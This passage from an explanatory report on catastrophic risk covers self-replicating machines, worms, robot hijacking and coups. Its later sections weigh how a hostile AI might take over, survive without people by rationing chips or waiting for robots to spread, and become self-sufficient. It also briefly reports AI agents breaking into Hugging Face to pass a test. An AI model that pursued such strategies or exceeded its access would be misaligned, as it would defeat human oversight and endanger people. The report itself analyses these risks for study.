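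One of Freitas's own scenarios also leaves much less time. Airborne replicators living on sunlight and the gases of the air could blot out the sun in two days. Only about three and a half hours would pass between dimming it by 1%, which instruments of the time could detect, and blocking it completely. Freitas thought that better dust monitors might detect them sooner. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing list post, Hal Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build such a replicator, because it would have to consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Most of the larger designs proposed at the time also needed other elements.

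Freitas thought it highly unlikely that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would arise purely by accident. He worried more about an attacker whose replicators would multiply quietly and only later start destroying things. He called for an immediate international ban on experiments with replicators that forage for themselves, except biological or simulated ones. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. Joy replied that a worldwide defence of the kind Freitas had in mind would be too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle answered that attempts to block the research would fail and mainly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defences.

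### Factories that cannot run away

By 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that the debate had gone wrong. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that molecular-scale manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves.

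Phoenix and Drexler proposed fixed factories instead of free-living assemblers. A small factory could make the parts of a larger one, so production could still grow exponentially. But the machines inside would be fastened in place, run on prepared chemicals, and follow instructions from an outside computer. In von Neumann's terms, the factory would be a constructor without its own copy of the instructions. Like a car assembly line, it could not escape and live in a forest. A manufacturer would gain nothing by adding the ability to move about, digest leaves and carry a complete blueprint, and each would be difficult to engineer.

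This makes an accident much less plausible, but somebody who wanted a weapon might accept the extra difficulty. Phoenix made the same point and complained that alarm over grey goo was distracting people from deliberate abuse. He and Drexler maintained that runaway replicators were physically possible, though nobody could build them with the tools of the time.

### What engineers have built

The best-known robot to copy itself did so in 2005. In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues describe a tower of four motorised cubes at Cornell University, each ten centimetres across. The tower bends over, sets down its top cube and stacks others on it. The new tower helps with the last steps because the old one cannot reach over it. Copying takes about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied finished cubes containing motors, magnets and computers, placed them at fixed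 pick-up points, and provided electricity through the table. The robot assembled its copy from four cubes but could not make any of them. Von Neumann had warned that choosing parts that are too large and too capable defines the problem away.

Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath developed RepRap, an open-design 3D printer that comes closer to making its own parts. The first version, in 2008, could print about half of its own components, not counting nuts and bolts. People still had to buy the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble the printer, so RepRap printers reproduce with human help, much as Butler said machines would.

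*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman and colleagues, 2021) describes "xenobots", clumps of a few thousand frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. When the researchers put them in a dish of loose frog cells, the clumps pushed some of the cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimmers in about five days. Round clumps usually stopped replicating after a generation or two. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs in simulation and keeps the best, found that a C-shaped clump would do better, and in the laboratory this shape kept replicating for up to four generations. The researchers had to supply fresh frog cells for every generation, and those cells were the difficult part to make.

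*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder et al., 2025) describes robots built from magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten. Hod Lipson, who also worked on the Cornell cubes, led the research group. The robots grow by attaching more bars, and a pyramid-shaped one moved about two-thirds faster downhill after it picked up an extra bar to use as a walking stick. These robots could do more with the modules they found than the Cornell cubes could twenty years earlier, but they were no closer to making the modules, since each bar already contained its own motors, battery and controller.

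None of these machines could threaten anyone, because they all work in a place that people have prepared and stocked for them, and they stop when people no longer restock it.

### Worms

Programs without intelligence already copy themselves on a large scale. A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. In von Neumann's terms, it is little more than the chain of instructions. The infected computers act as constructor and copier, using their owners' electricity. Closure is hardly a problem, because every vulnerable computer already has everything the worm needs.

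On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause serious disruption across the internet. It broke into computers by exploiting flaws in common programs and guessing passwords. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. It deleted nothing, but a badly chosen rule let copies pile up until the computers were too slow to use. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a positive answer, so he programmed it to stay anyway one time in seven. Official estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

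Morris had not intended this, and he tried to stop it. A friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Morris had lost control of a program that had no intelligence.

SQL Slammer spread much faster. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The program was only 376 bytes long and sent copies of itself to random internet addresses as fast as the connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, which takes about sixteen doublings, or under two and a half minutes at that rate. It took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable computers because the copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread.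 Heat would limit Freitas's replicators in a similar way.

The Slammer worm had no destructive instructions, but the traffic it created by copying itself shut down thousands of Bank of America's cash machines, delayed flights and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper. It also disabled a safety display for nearly five hours at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, which was not running at the time.

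A worm can do much more damage if someone adds a payload, which corresponds to von Neumann's device D. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread automatically and made computers unusable. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

Worms can therefore spread faster than people can respond, but they have not come close to killing millions of people. The number of vulnerable computers limits their spread, and a worm with fixed rules cannot find a new way in when people close the old one. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm used, and network operators could block the worm by filtering one type of traffic. Stray copies were still circulating more than ten years later, but they did little harm. A worm could do more harm if it reached computers that controlled dangerous machinery, so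 the danger of code that spreads between robots is that it could hijack them.

### Where a replicator would need intelligence

Software can copy itself without AI. People wrote the Morris and Slammer worms by hand, and both followed fixed rules. It is still uncertain whether such a program could cause a catastrophe.

Free-living physical replicators probably would not need intelligence to run either, since bacteria multiply without it, but designing them might. Von Neumann explained the logic in 1949, but engineers still have not built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Since the replacement test covers design too, grey goo would be AI-dependent if only an AI could design the replicators, and AI-amplified if human engineers could also design them, but more slowly. Nobody knows yet which is true. The xenobots are a small example of amplification, because round clumps could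 already copy themselves before the algorithm found a shape that did it for longer.

Larger robots are too complicated to copy themselves from leaves and air, so they need mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Fixed rules can run much of this on an ordinary day, and robots that follow programmed cycles have long helped to build other robots. But when a supplier goes bankrupt, a furnace cracks or a shipment of bearings is the wrong size, somebody has to find a solution, and people do this now. If the robots turned on them, people could stop doing this work and could also blow up the bridges used to supply the factories. An army of self-copying robots would then need either human accomplices to keep its factories supplied or AI that could run them without people.

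## The view that the threat is people who command or hijack robots

Some people think that human accomplices are the real danger in every story about robot armies, including armies that copy themselves. In their view, robots do not revolt, and they attack people only because somebody makes them. They think a robot only helps a person who already wants to do harm to do more of it, from further away and at less risk. They include security analysts, researchers who look for flaws in robots, and people who study coups.

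The events they worry about are not uprisings in this report's sense, because the machines obey whoever controls them. Harmful orders can reach a fleet of robots in three ways:

- *Command by the owner.* A government, an army or a company orders its own robots to attack. Nobody breaks in, and the robots work as their makers intended.
- *Hijacking by an outsider.* Someone finds a flaw in robots that belong to other people and takes control of them, usually until the owner or the maker notices and closes the gap.
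- *Misuse of built-in access.* A supplier, or a state that can put pressure on the supplier, gives harmful orders through a channel that the robots have for ordinary reasons, such as software updates.

Criminals have already hijacked household robots. In the best-known case, reported by ABC News in Australia, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities in May 2024 and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers. They also used one to chase a dog. They did little harm because a robot vacuum cleaner isn't capable of much.

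### RAND's table of threats

In the RAND report *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) present a detailed version of this view. They describe the world's robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. They expect the robots and the users of AI tools to far outnumber everyone who works for the American government, including soldiers. They call a compromised robot an "insider threat" because it is already in the home, the street or the workplace when someone turns it against the people there.

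Their table, shortened here, sorts the threats by who is behind them and how bad they could get.

| Who is behind it | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | No entry |
| Organised groups | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
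| Hostile states | Threats against leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |

The table has no entry for a catastrophe caused by one person. Its "catastrophic" column also covers events far below this report's threshold, since several mass-casualty events might kill hundreds or thousands of people rather than millions.

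In their worst cases, Vermeer and colleagues assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A state, something like a state, or a misaligned AGI directs large numbers of robots to attack infrastructure and the people nearby. Their main example is a coordinated attack on a large port area that would put about a million people at direct risk and disrupt a third of American container shipping capacity. They note that experts disagree on when AGI will arrive.

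Vermeer and colleagues claim that one software update might be enough to put millions of robots under the control of an enemy equipped with AI. An update can't change a robot's body, so the harm would depend on what the robots could already physically do. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they most fear robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. One update would also reach only robots that share the same software or supplier, unless the attacker could break into many makers' products at once. The claim is therefore about a fleet that people may build and has little bearing on the robots they already own.

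The paper leaves out robots that a hostile country builds and sends to war, so it barely covers command by an owner. It also includes misaligned AGI among the attackers, which goes beyond the view that people are the threat, because there is no human culprit if an AI system that nobody controls hijacks the robots.

Who controls the robots matters in practice because a government has to decide whom to act against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had taken over robots, drones, and control systems for water and power. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed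 China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread that far. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario.

### What researchers have managed to hijack

Evidence that outsiders can take over large machines goes back at least to 2015, when the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. A journalist was driving it on a motorway, and the car slowed even though he was pressing the accelerator. The researchers could also disable the brakes at low speed, but could steer the car only when it was reversing slowly. Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

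Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries from such an attack, and that this one had required extensive technical knowledge and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Miller and Valasek warned that someone could write a worm that spread from one vulnerable car to the next, and begged readers not to. They did not write one themselves, and had shown that they could interfere with one car at a time. The recall figure counts the vehicles that needed a repair.

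A person was driving the Jeep, so it was not a robot. The closest equivalent for robots is a flaw in machines from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots in large numbers. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the flaw in September 2025, and it gave an attacker complete control of several models, including two humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knows.

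The two researchers said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby with nobody directing it. Makris said an attacker "might have access to an army of robots". The demonstration they published only restarted a robot. They said they first contacted Unitree in May and the company stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

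Researchers at Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, came closer to causing physical harm. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, in which Darknavy's Shipei Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the published summary of a conference talk, Qu claims to have a way to take complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. For that remote attack, the summary specifically mentions access to the camera and speaker. At the same conference, according to heise online's *39C3*, the team showed a robot punching a test dummy, but only after two weeks of intensive work on its software.

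In Darknavy's demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, one compromised humanoid infected another over a short distance. This is the nearest anyone has publicly come to a robot worm, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other cases. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* is a second-hand report, and Qu's summary does not mention the infection. Even if the report is accurate, the demonstration involved a couple of robots in a place the researchers had chosen. A worm spreading through a city would have to find vulnerable robots that were switched on and close enough together, and most homes and offices have no humanoid robot.

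These cases show that one flaw can affect every machine of a given model, the same weakness Paul Scharre saw in autonomous weapons with shared software. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could direct thousands of hijacked machines towards a common purpose. None of the attackers tried to do this, and in each case people who wanted the flaws fixed found them first.

### Access that the maker already has

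Makers of connected machines often keep remote access to them so they can repair faults and send updates, and a company or a government could use that access against the owners without having to find a security flaw. In 2022 Russian troops stole tractors and combine harvesters worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the machines would not work when they reached Chechnya because someone had locked them remotely. The same lock would also disable a tractor that a farmer had paid for.

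It can also be hard to tell deliberate access from carelessness. Makris, who had earlier found a hidden way into another Unitree model, asked whether the company was introducing such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and thought both equally bad. IEEE Spectrum reports that Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without notice to their owners. The data might include sound and pictures. Neither finding shows that anyone in China meant to use the robots as weapons.

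Yicai's reporting offers an innocent explanation for some of the openness. A robotics engineer told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots in the previous year went to research, education and consumers. They often left the factory with remote login and direct motor control switched on, which is convenient for people who want to experiment. Car makers usually turn such functions off before sale.

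Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese companies will become the main suppliers of robots to the United States, because a hostile government could then have a very large number of insiders. This concern is reasonable, though it applies to any country that buys most of its robots from a rival. If the supplier used its access to attack, customers everywhere would stop trusting its products, and it could probably mount a surprise attack only once. A government might accept these consequences in a war, so the threat is more serious as part of a wider conflict than as an isolated act.

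### How many operators an army of robots needs

Taking over ten thousand robots does not give an attacker ten thousand useful soldiers, because somebody or something has to tell each machine what to do next. Engineers have a measure for this, developed for people who supervise several robots in jobs such as search and rescue. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can run at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it as

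$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to get the robot working well again. The 1 in the formula is the robot the operator has just attended to, and the fraction is the number of other robots the operator can attend to before the first needs attention again.

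Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* from the share of an operator's attention that each robot needs. A robot that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up 1/31 of the operator's time, so one operator can run 31 such robots.

Controlling 10,000 robots takes 10,000 operators if each steers one robot, but only 323 if each handles 31 (a fan-out of 31). The table shows how sensitive this number is to both times, which are assumptions.

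| Minutes a robot runs alone | Minutes of attention it then needs | Robots per operator | Operators for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant steering | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1,667 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 1,429 |
| 30 | 1 | 31 | 323 |
| 480 (eight hours) | 1 | 481 | 21 |

These figures are for operators on duty at any one moment. An army would need about 1,360 operators to fill 323 posts day and night if each worked 40 hours a week. With one operator steering each robot at a time, it would need 42,000.

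Fan-out is an upper limit, and Crandall and colleagues derive it for identical robots that work independently. An operator with 31 such robots is busy every minute. If two of them need his attention at once, one has to wait, which delays the robots after it. Crandall and colleagues also point out that an operator needs time to understand what has happened to a robot he has been ignoring, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime.

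Mixed teams are harder to run because the operator must attend to every robot before its neglect time runs out. If one of the 31 robots is damaged and can operate alone for only ten minutes, an operator who visits them in turn will reach it far too late, because the other 30 take half an hour.

Olsen and Goodrich describe other limits. Robots that start in the same crowded place get in one another's way, so extra machines add nothing. People can also remember only so much about what each robot is doing, so the effort per robot rises with the number of robots. A robot's neglect time depends on its surroundings as well as its design, and falls when there are more obstacles, especially moving ones.

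People who fight back are about as difficult an obstacle as a robot can meet, because they block doors, paint over cameras and change their methods when the old ones fail. If resistance cut the neglect time from 30 minutes to one, the same 10,000 robots would need 5,000 operators instead of 323. An attacker who had planned for 323 would lose control of most of the fleet when the fight became serious.

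He could avoid the problem by sending one identical command to every robot. A fleet of any size would then need no operators after the first transmission, but the robots could not adapt to anything he did not foresee. If each robot gets stuck at random, after 30 minutes on average, and nobody frees it, about 1,350 of 10,000 robots will still be moving after an hour, 183 after two hours and 25 after three.

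A single command is therefore best suited to harm that is over quickly or needs no further decisions. For example, a command to stop every vehicle of one make could paralyse a country's transport for days. A command can also include instructions for obstacles, such as a locked door, which makes it a program. But whoever writes the program has to guess how people will resist.

A large state could supply the operators for a fleet much bigger than 10,000. At a fan-out of 31, a million robots would need about 32,000 operators, fewer than many armies have soldiers. At a fan-out of two, they would need half a million. A criminal gang could not supply either number. By the replacement test, a large robot attack by a state may be possible without AI, although AI would amplify it by letting each robot run longer alone. A small group would probably depend on AI for the same attack, because it has no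 other source of labour. This fits RAND's table, in which only groups and states reach the last column, but it suggests that a state might get part of the way to that column before anyone builds AGI.

### Robots and coups

Anyone who operates a robot force could refuse an order. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume argued that rulers ultimately depend on opinion, because their subjects are stronger than they are. He wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but must have "led his mamalukes, or praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". A ruler with a robot army would not need to win over soldiers in this way, and some people therefore think that automated forces would make it easier to seize power or to keep it illegally.

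The research organisation Forethought is among the main proponents of this argument. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says governments are accountable partly because soldiers and officials can refuse or delay plainly unlawful orders. Its example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and parliament voted it down within hours. Some commanders refused orders during the crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. AI systems that were personally loyal to a leader, or had no limits on what they would do, could remove this check.

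Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought. They worry about military systems that openly obey one leader and about hidden loyalties that a developer or a foreign power might build into such systems. They point out that a plotter need not control a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the other forces stayed out of the fight.

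Refusal is a less reliable check than the argument implies. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him, and other units cleared Tiananmen Square. Soldiers have taken part in many massacres. They also carry out most coups, so an army with fewer soldiers would have fewer potential plotters. Whether automation makes coups more likely overall would then depend on who gives the robots their orders and how many people have to approve them.

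In *Seizing Power* (2014), the American political scientist Naunihal Singh gives another reason for doubt. He argues that a coup is more a problem of coordination than a battle, because soldiers try to avoid fighting one another and join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to seize the broadcasting stations and make their victory look certain. A broadcast would not sway robots, and this might help whichever side controlled them. A government that kept control of its robots could put down a coup that would have succeeded against wavering soldiers.

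More intelligent robots might even restore the check. A machine with fixed rules will blockade a parliament building for anyone who has the right codes, because it cannot recognise an unlawful order. An AI system could in principle recognise one and refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to build systems that obey the law and will not help with a coup. But the people who configure such a system could also train it not to refuse, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

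How much autonomy the robots would need depends on the stage of the coup. Seizing a few buildings overnight requires very little. A few hundred operators could steer a few hundred machines one to one, or about ten thousand at a fan-out of 31 robots per operator if hardly anyone resisted. The plotter could pick the operators for their loyalty and watch them at work, which is much easier than securing the obedience of ten thousand soldiers scattered across a city. Holding the streets for weeks against hostile crowds would need far more people, or robots that could handle resistance on their own.

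Needing fewer people would also matter if the new rulers wanted to kill on a large scale. Past mass killings have often involved large numbers of willing people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least half a million died. A government with enough armed robots might need only a fraction as many participants. This would be an AI-amplified pathway to catastrophe rather than an AI-dependent one, because governments have killed millions without robots.

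A new regime also needs more than armed force. In March 1920 troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor of Germany. The soldiers obeyed him, and most of the army declined to fire on them. But workers went on strike across the country, civil servants ignored his instructions and the central bank refused to give him money, so he gave up after four days. Robot soldiers would not have run the ministries or the railways for him. To manage without the people who refused to cooperate, he would have needed AI that could do their jobs, most of which did not require a robot.

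## Whether a hostile AI would need robots

An AI that seized power would, like Wolfgang Kapp, still depend on human labour. It could probably do the ministries' paperwork itself, but it would need people to repair the power lines that kept it running. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI might manage with an internet connection and a couple of human helpers. Others think it would need a large robot workforce before it could safely turn on people. They are partly answering different questions. One is whether an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots, and the other is whether it could survive or grow afterwards without human labour.

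### Killing without robots

Michael Vermeer, lead author of the RAND report on robot catastrophes, also led a small team that looked for ways an AI could drive humanity extinct. The team didn't ask whether an AI would try, only whether it could succeed. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team began with the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten extinction, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They thought this held for nuclear weapons, since an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably still leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that a combination of diseases, or industrial production of gases that warm the planet much more than carbon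 dioxide does, could in principle kill everyone.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

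Only the last requirement clearly suggests a need for robots, and it applies to extinction rather than to catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not be the extinction the team was looking for, but it would be hundreds of times worse than this report's threshold. An AI could start such a war without any plan for what to do afterward.

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, puts more weight on robots than almost anyone, as the title of his essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests. But he accepts that an AI without robots could kill everybody and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. He thinks it would need robots only to kill everyone and keep running afterwards. So there seems to be little disagreement that an AI could in principle cause a catastrophe without robots, but nobody has shown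 that it could get control of the weapons or people it would need.

### The supply-chain argument

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying in the same second. An essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would lose the people who run its power stations and make the spare parts. Even if the electricity lasted, GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, wear out after about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and much of their knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads.

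An AI might be able to work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. Good robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have excellent hands and still can't run a chip factory. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions.

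Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that an AI could secretly build the machines it needed. He imagines one with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also have to recruit thousands of skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were making and report it. If it chose a deserted island instead, it would have to build ports and airports first, and governments would still notice the deliveries.

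Turchin argues that an AI that built ordinary robots would be visible, and people could attack it before it finished. Until then it would depend on a few data centres, which are vulnerable to air strikes, sabotage and power cuts. Some writers therefore assume that a hostile AI would use nanotechnology, which it might develop quickly and out of sight. Turchin wanted a scenario that did not depend on such technology, so he proposed that the AI would first take over one country through human puppets. Robots there would build more robots, mostly underground, until they could replace the human economy. The AI would then attack everyone else. Turchin expects some of the robots to be humanoid so that they can operate machines designed for people, not so that they can serve as weapons.

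His scenario shows how much an AI would have to build to do without people. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that the construction might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. He also thinks the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which a country could hardly hide, as he partly admits.

### How an AI might get round the problem

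An AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everybody. This is a fair point about deliberate extermination, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes in general, because an AI with a short-term goal could kill millions as a side effect of reaching it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were planning for their own future. An AI could also want to survive but overestimate its ability to run a power grid.

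The AI could instead keep people working. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the AI would have to win over or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries. However, it might not need to persuade most of them. Power-station workers already keep data centres running because they get paid and their families need electricity too. If an AI controlled a government, most of them might keep turning up for work, as people have done under many conquerors. They could also go on strike, as the Germans did in 1920, so an AI that depended on them would have to leave them something they would lose by striking. This would be a takeover without extinction, though it could still involve what Adam Bales calls domination.

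An AI could also wait until robots were common. The factory permits and suspicious workers that Lee describes would then be no obstacle, because companies would be building the robots openly to make money. AI Impacts' point about practice would also be much weaker, since an AI running a factory for a chip company could practise without alarming anybody. But waiting would be risky for the AI, because people might discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model, and Turchin points out that rival AI systems would have time to catch up.

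Finally, a small surviving base might be enough to rebuild from. A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties by ignoring obvious partial solutions. One such solution would be to ration chips. If an AI has *S* chips in stock, runs *n* of them at a time, and each lasts *L* years in use, the stock lasts

$$t = \frac{S \times L}{n}$$

years. With a million chips that last six years each, an AI that ran them all at once would have six years, while one that ran 10,000 at a time would have 600. The real figure would be lower because chips also deteriorate in storage, but even a tenth of it would give the AI decades. Solar panels can last for decades as well, so the AI might not need a power grid.

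The calculation weakens the claim that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, but something would still have to replace failed chips and clean the panels. A small base might manage with a few hundred robots or prisoners. To grow again, the AI would have to reopen mines and learn to make chips, perhaps with very little computing power to spare.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, tries to define the point at which AI would no longer need people. She describes a population of AI systems that, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This is 100% closure, with AI supplying the labour as well as the parts. She offers the concept as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", a term vague enough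 that some people think companies have already built it.

It is a demanding standard. Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran short. Whether they met the standard would also depend on what people had installed, so an AI capable of running every power station would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them.

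Cotra says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would die too. But she adds that they might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

In a later post, Cotra separates three stages of automation. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep an industry going without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. Farming has not reached even the first stage, because tractors still need people to drive and maintain them. She expects adequacy to be hard to recognise in AI research, because nobody would hand work over to machines that could only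 just do it. The same may be true of factories and power stations.

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI sooner than most people do. She thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. They discussed the difference in the magazine Asterisk (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

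Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is bad. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and companies could quickly build more. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Robots have trouble picking things up without crushing them. They may also cost too much, run out of battery in an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable copies once somebody has a prototype as good as a person.

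His evidence is that machines in the physical world have spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus. They were simple and seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to deal with particular faults in particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will probably train AI on that knowledge because they would profit from it, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

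Lee's objection seems stronger for the many unglamorous jobs further up the supply chain. If the only source of some material is a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that machines can't. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots would eventually be able to do all these jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines instead. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

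### The industrial explosion

Cotra's definition covers when AI could do without people, but not how fast it could grow after that. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that once robots can build factories and more robots, human labour no longer limits production, and the physical economy could grow faster than it ever has.

Davidson discusses three phases of this growth with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first phase, AI tells human workers what to do, which needs no robots. In the second, robots take over the physical work and can reproduce the whole industrial system. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that this system could double about once a year with existing physical technology. In the third, machines build things atom by atom, and the doubling time could fall to weeks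 or days. By comparison, an economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robot industry by another method. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. On a Forethought podcast, he put the doubling time at roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

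A simplified version of the calculation shows what the result depends on. Suppose that robots and factories produce new robots and factories worth a share *p* of their own value each year, and that a share *d* of them wears out. The doubling time is then

$$t_{\text{double}} = \frac{\ln 2}{p - d}$$

The table assumes that *p* is 0.8 and that a machine's average life is 1/*d* years. These are illustrative numbers, not Binder's.

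| Average life of a machine | Share that wears out each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 1 year |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 1 | None: the stock shrinks |

Lee's worry about repairs therefore matters to the industrial explosion as well, however intelligent the AI is.

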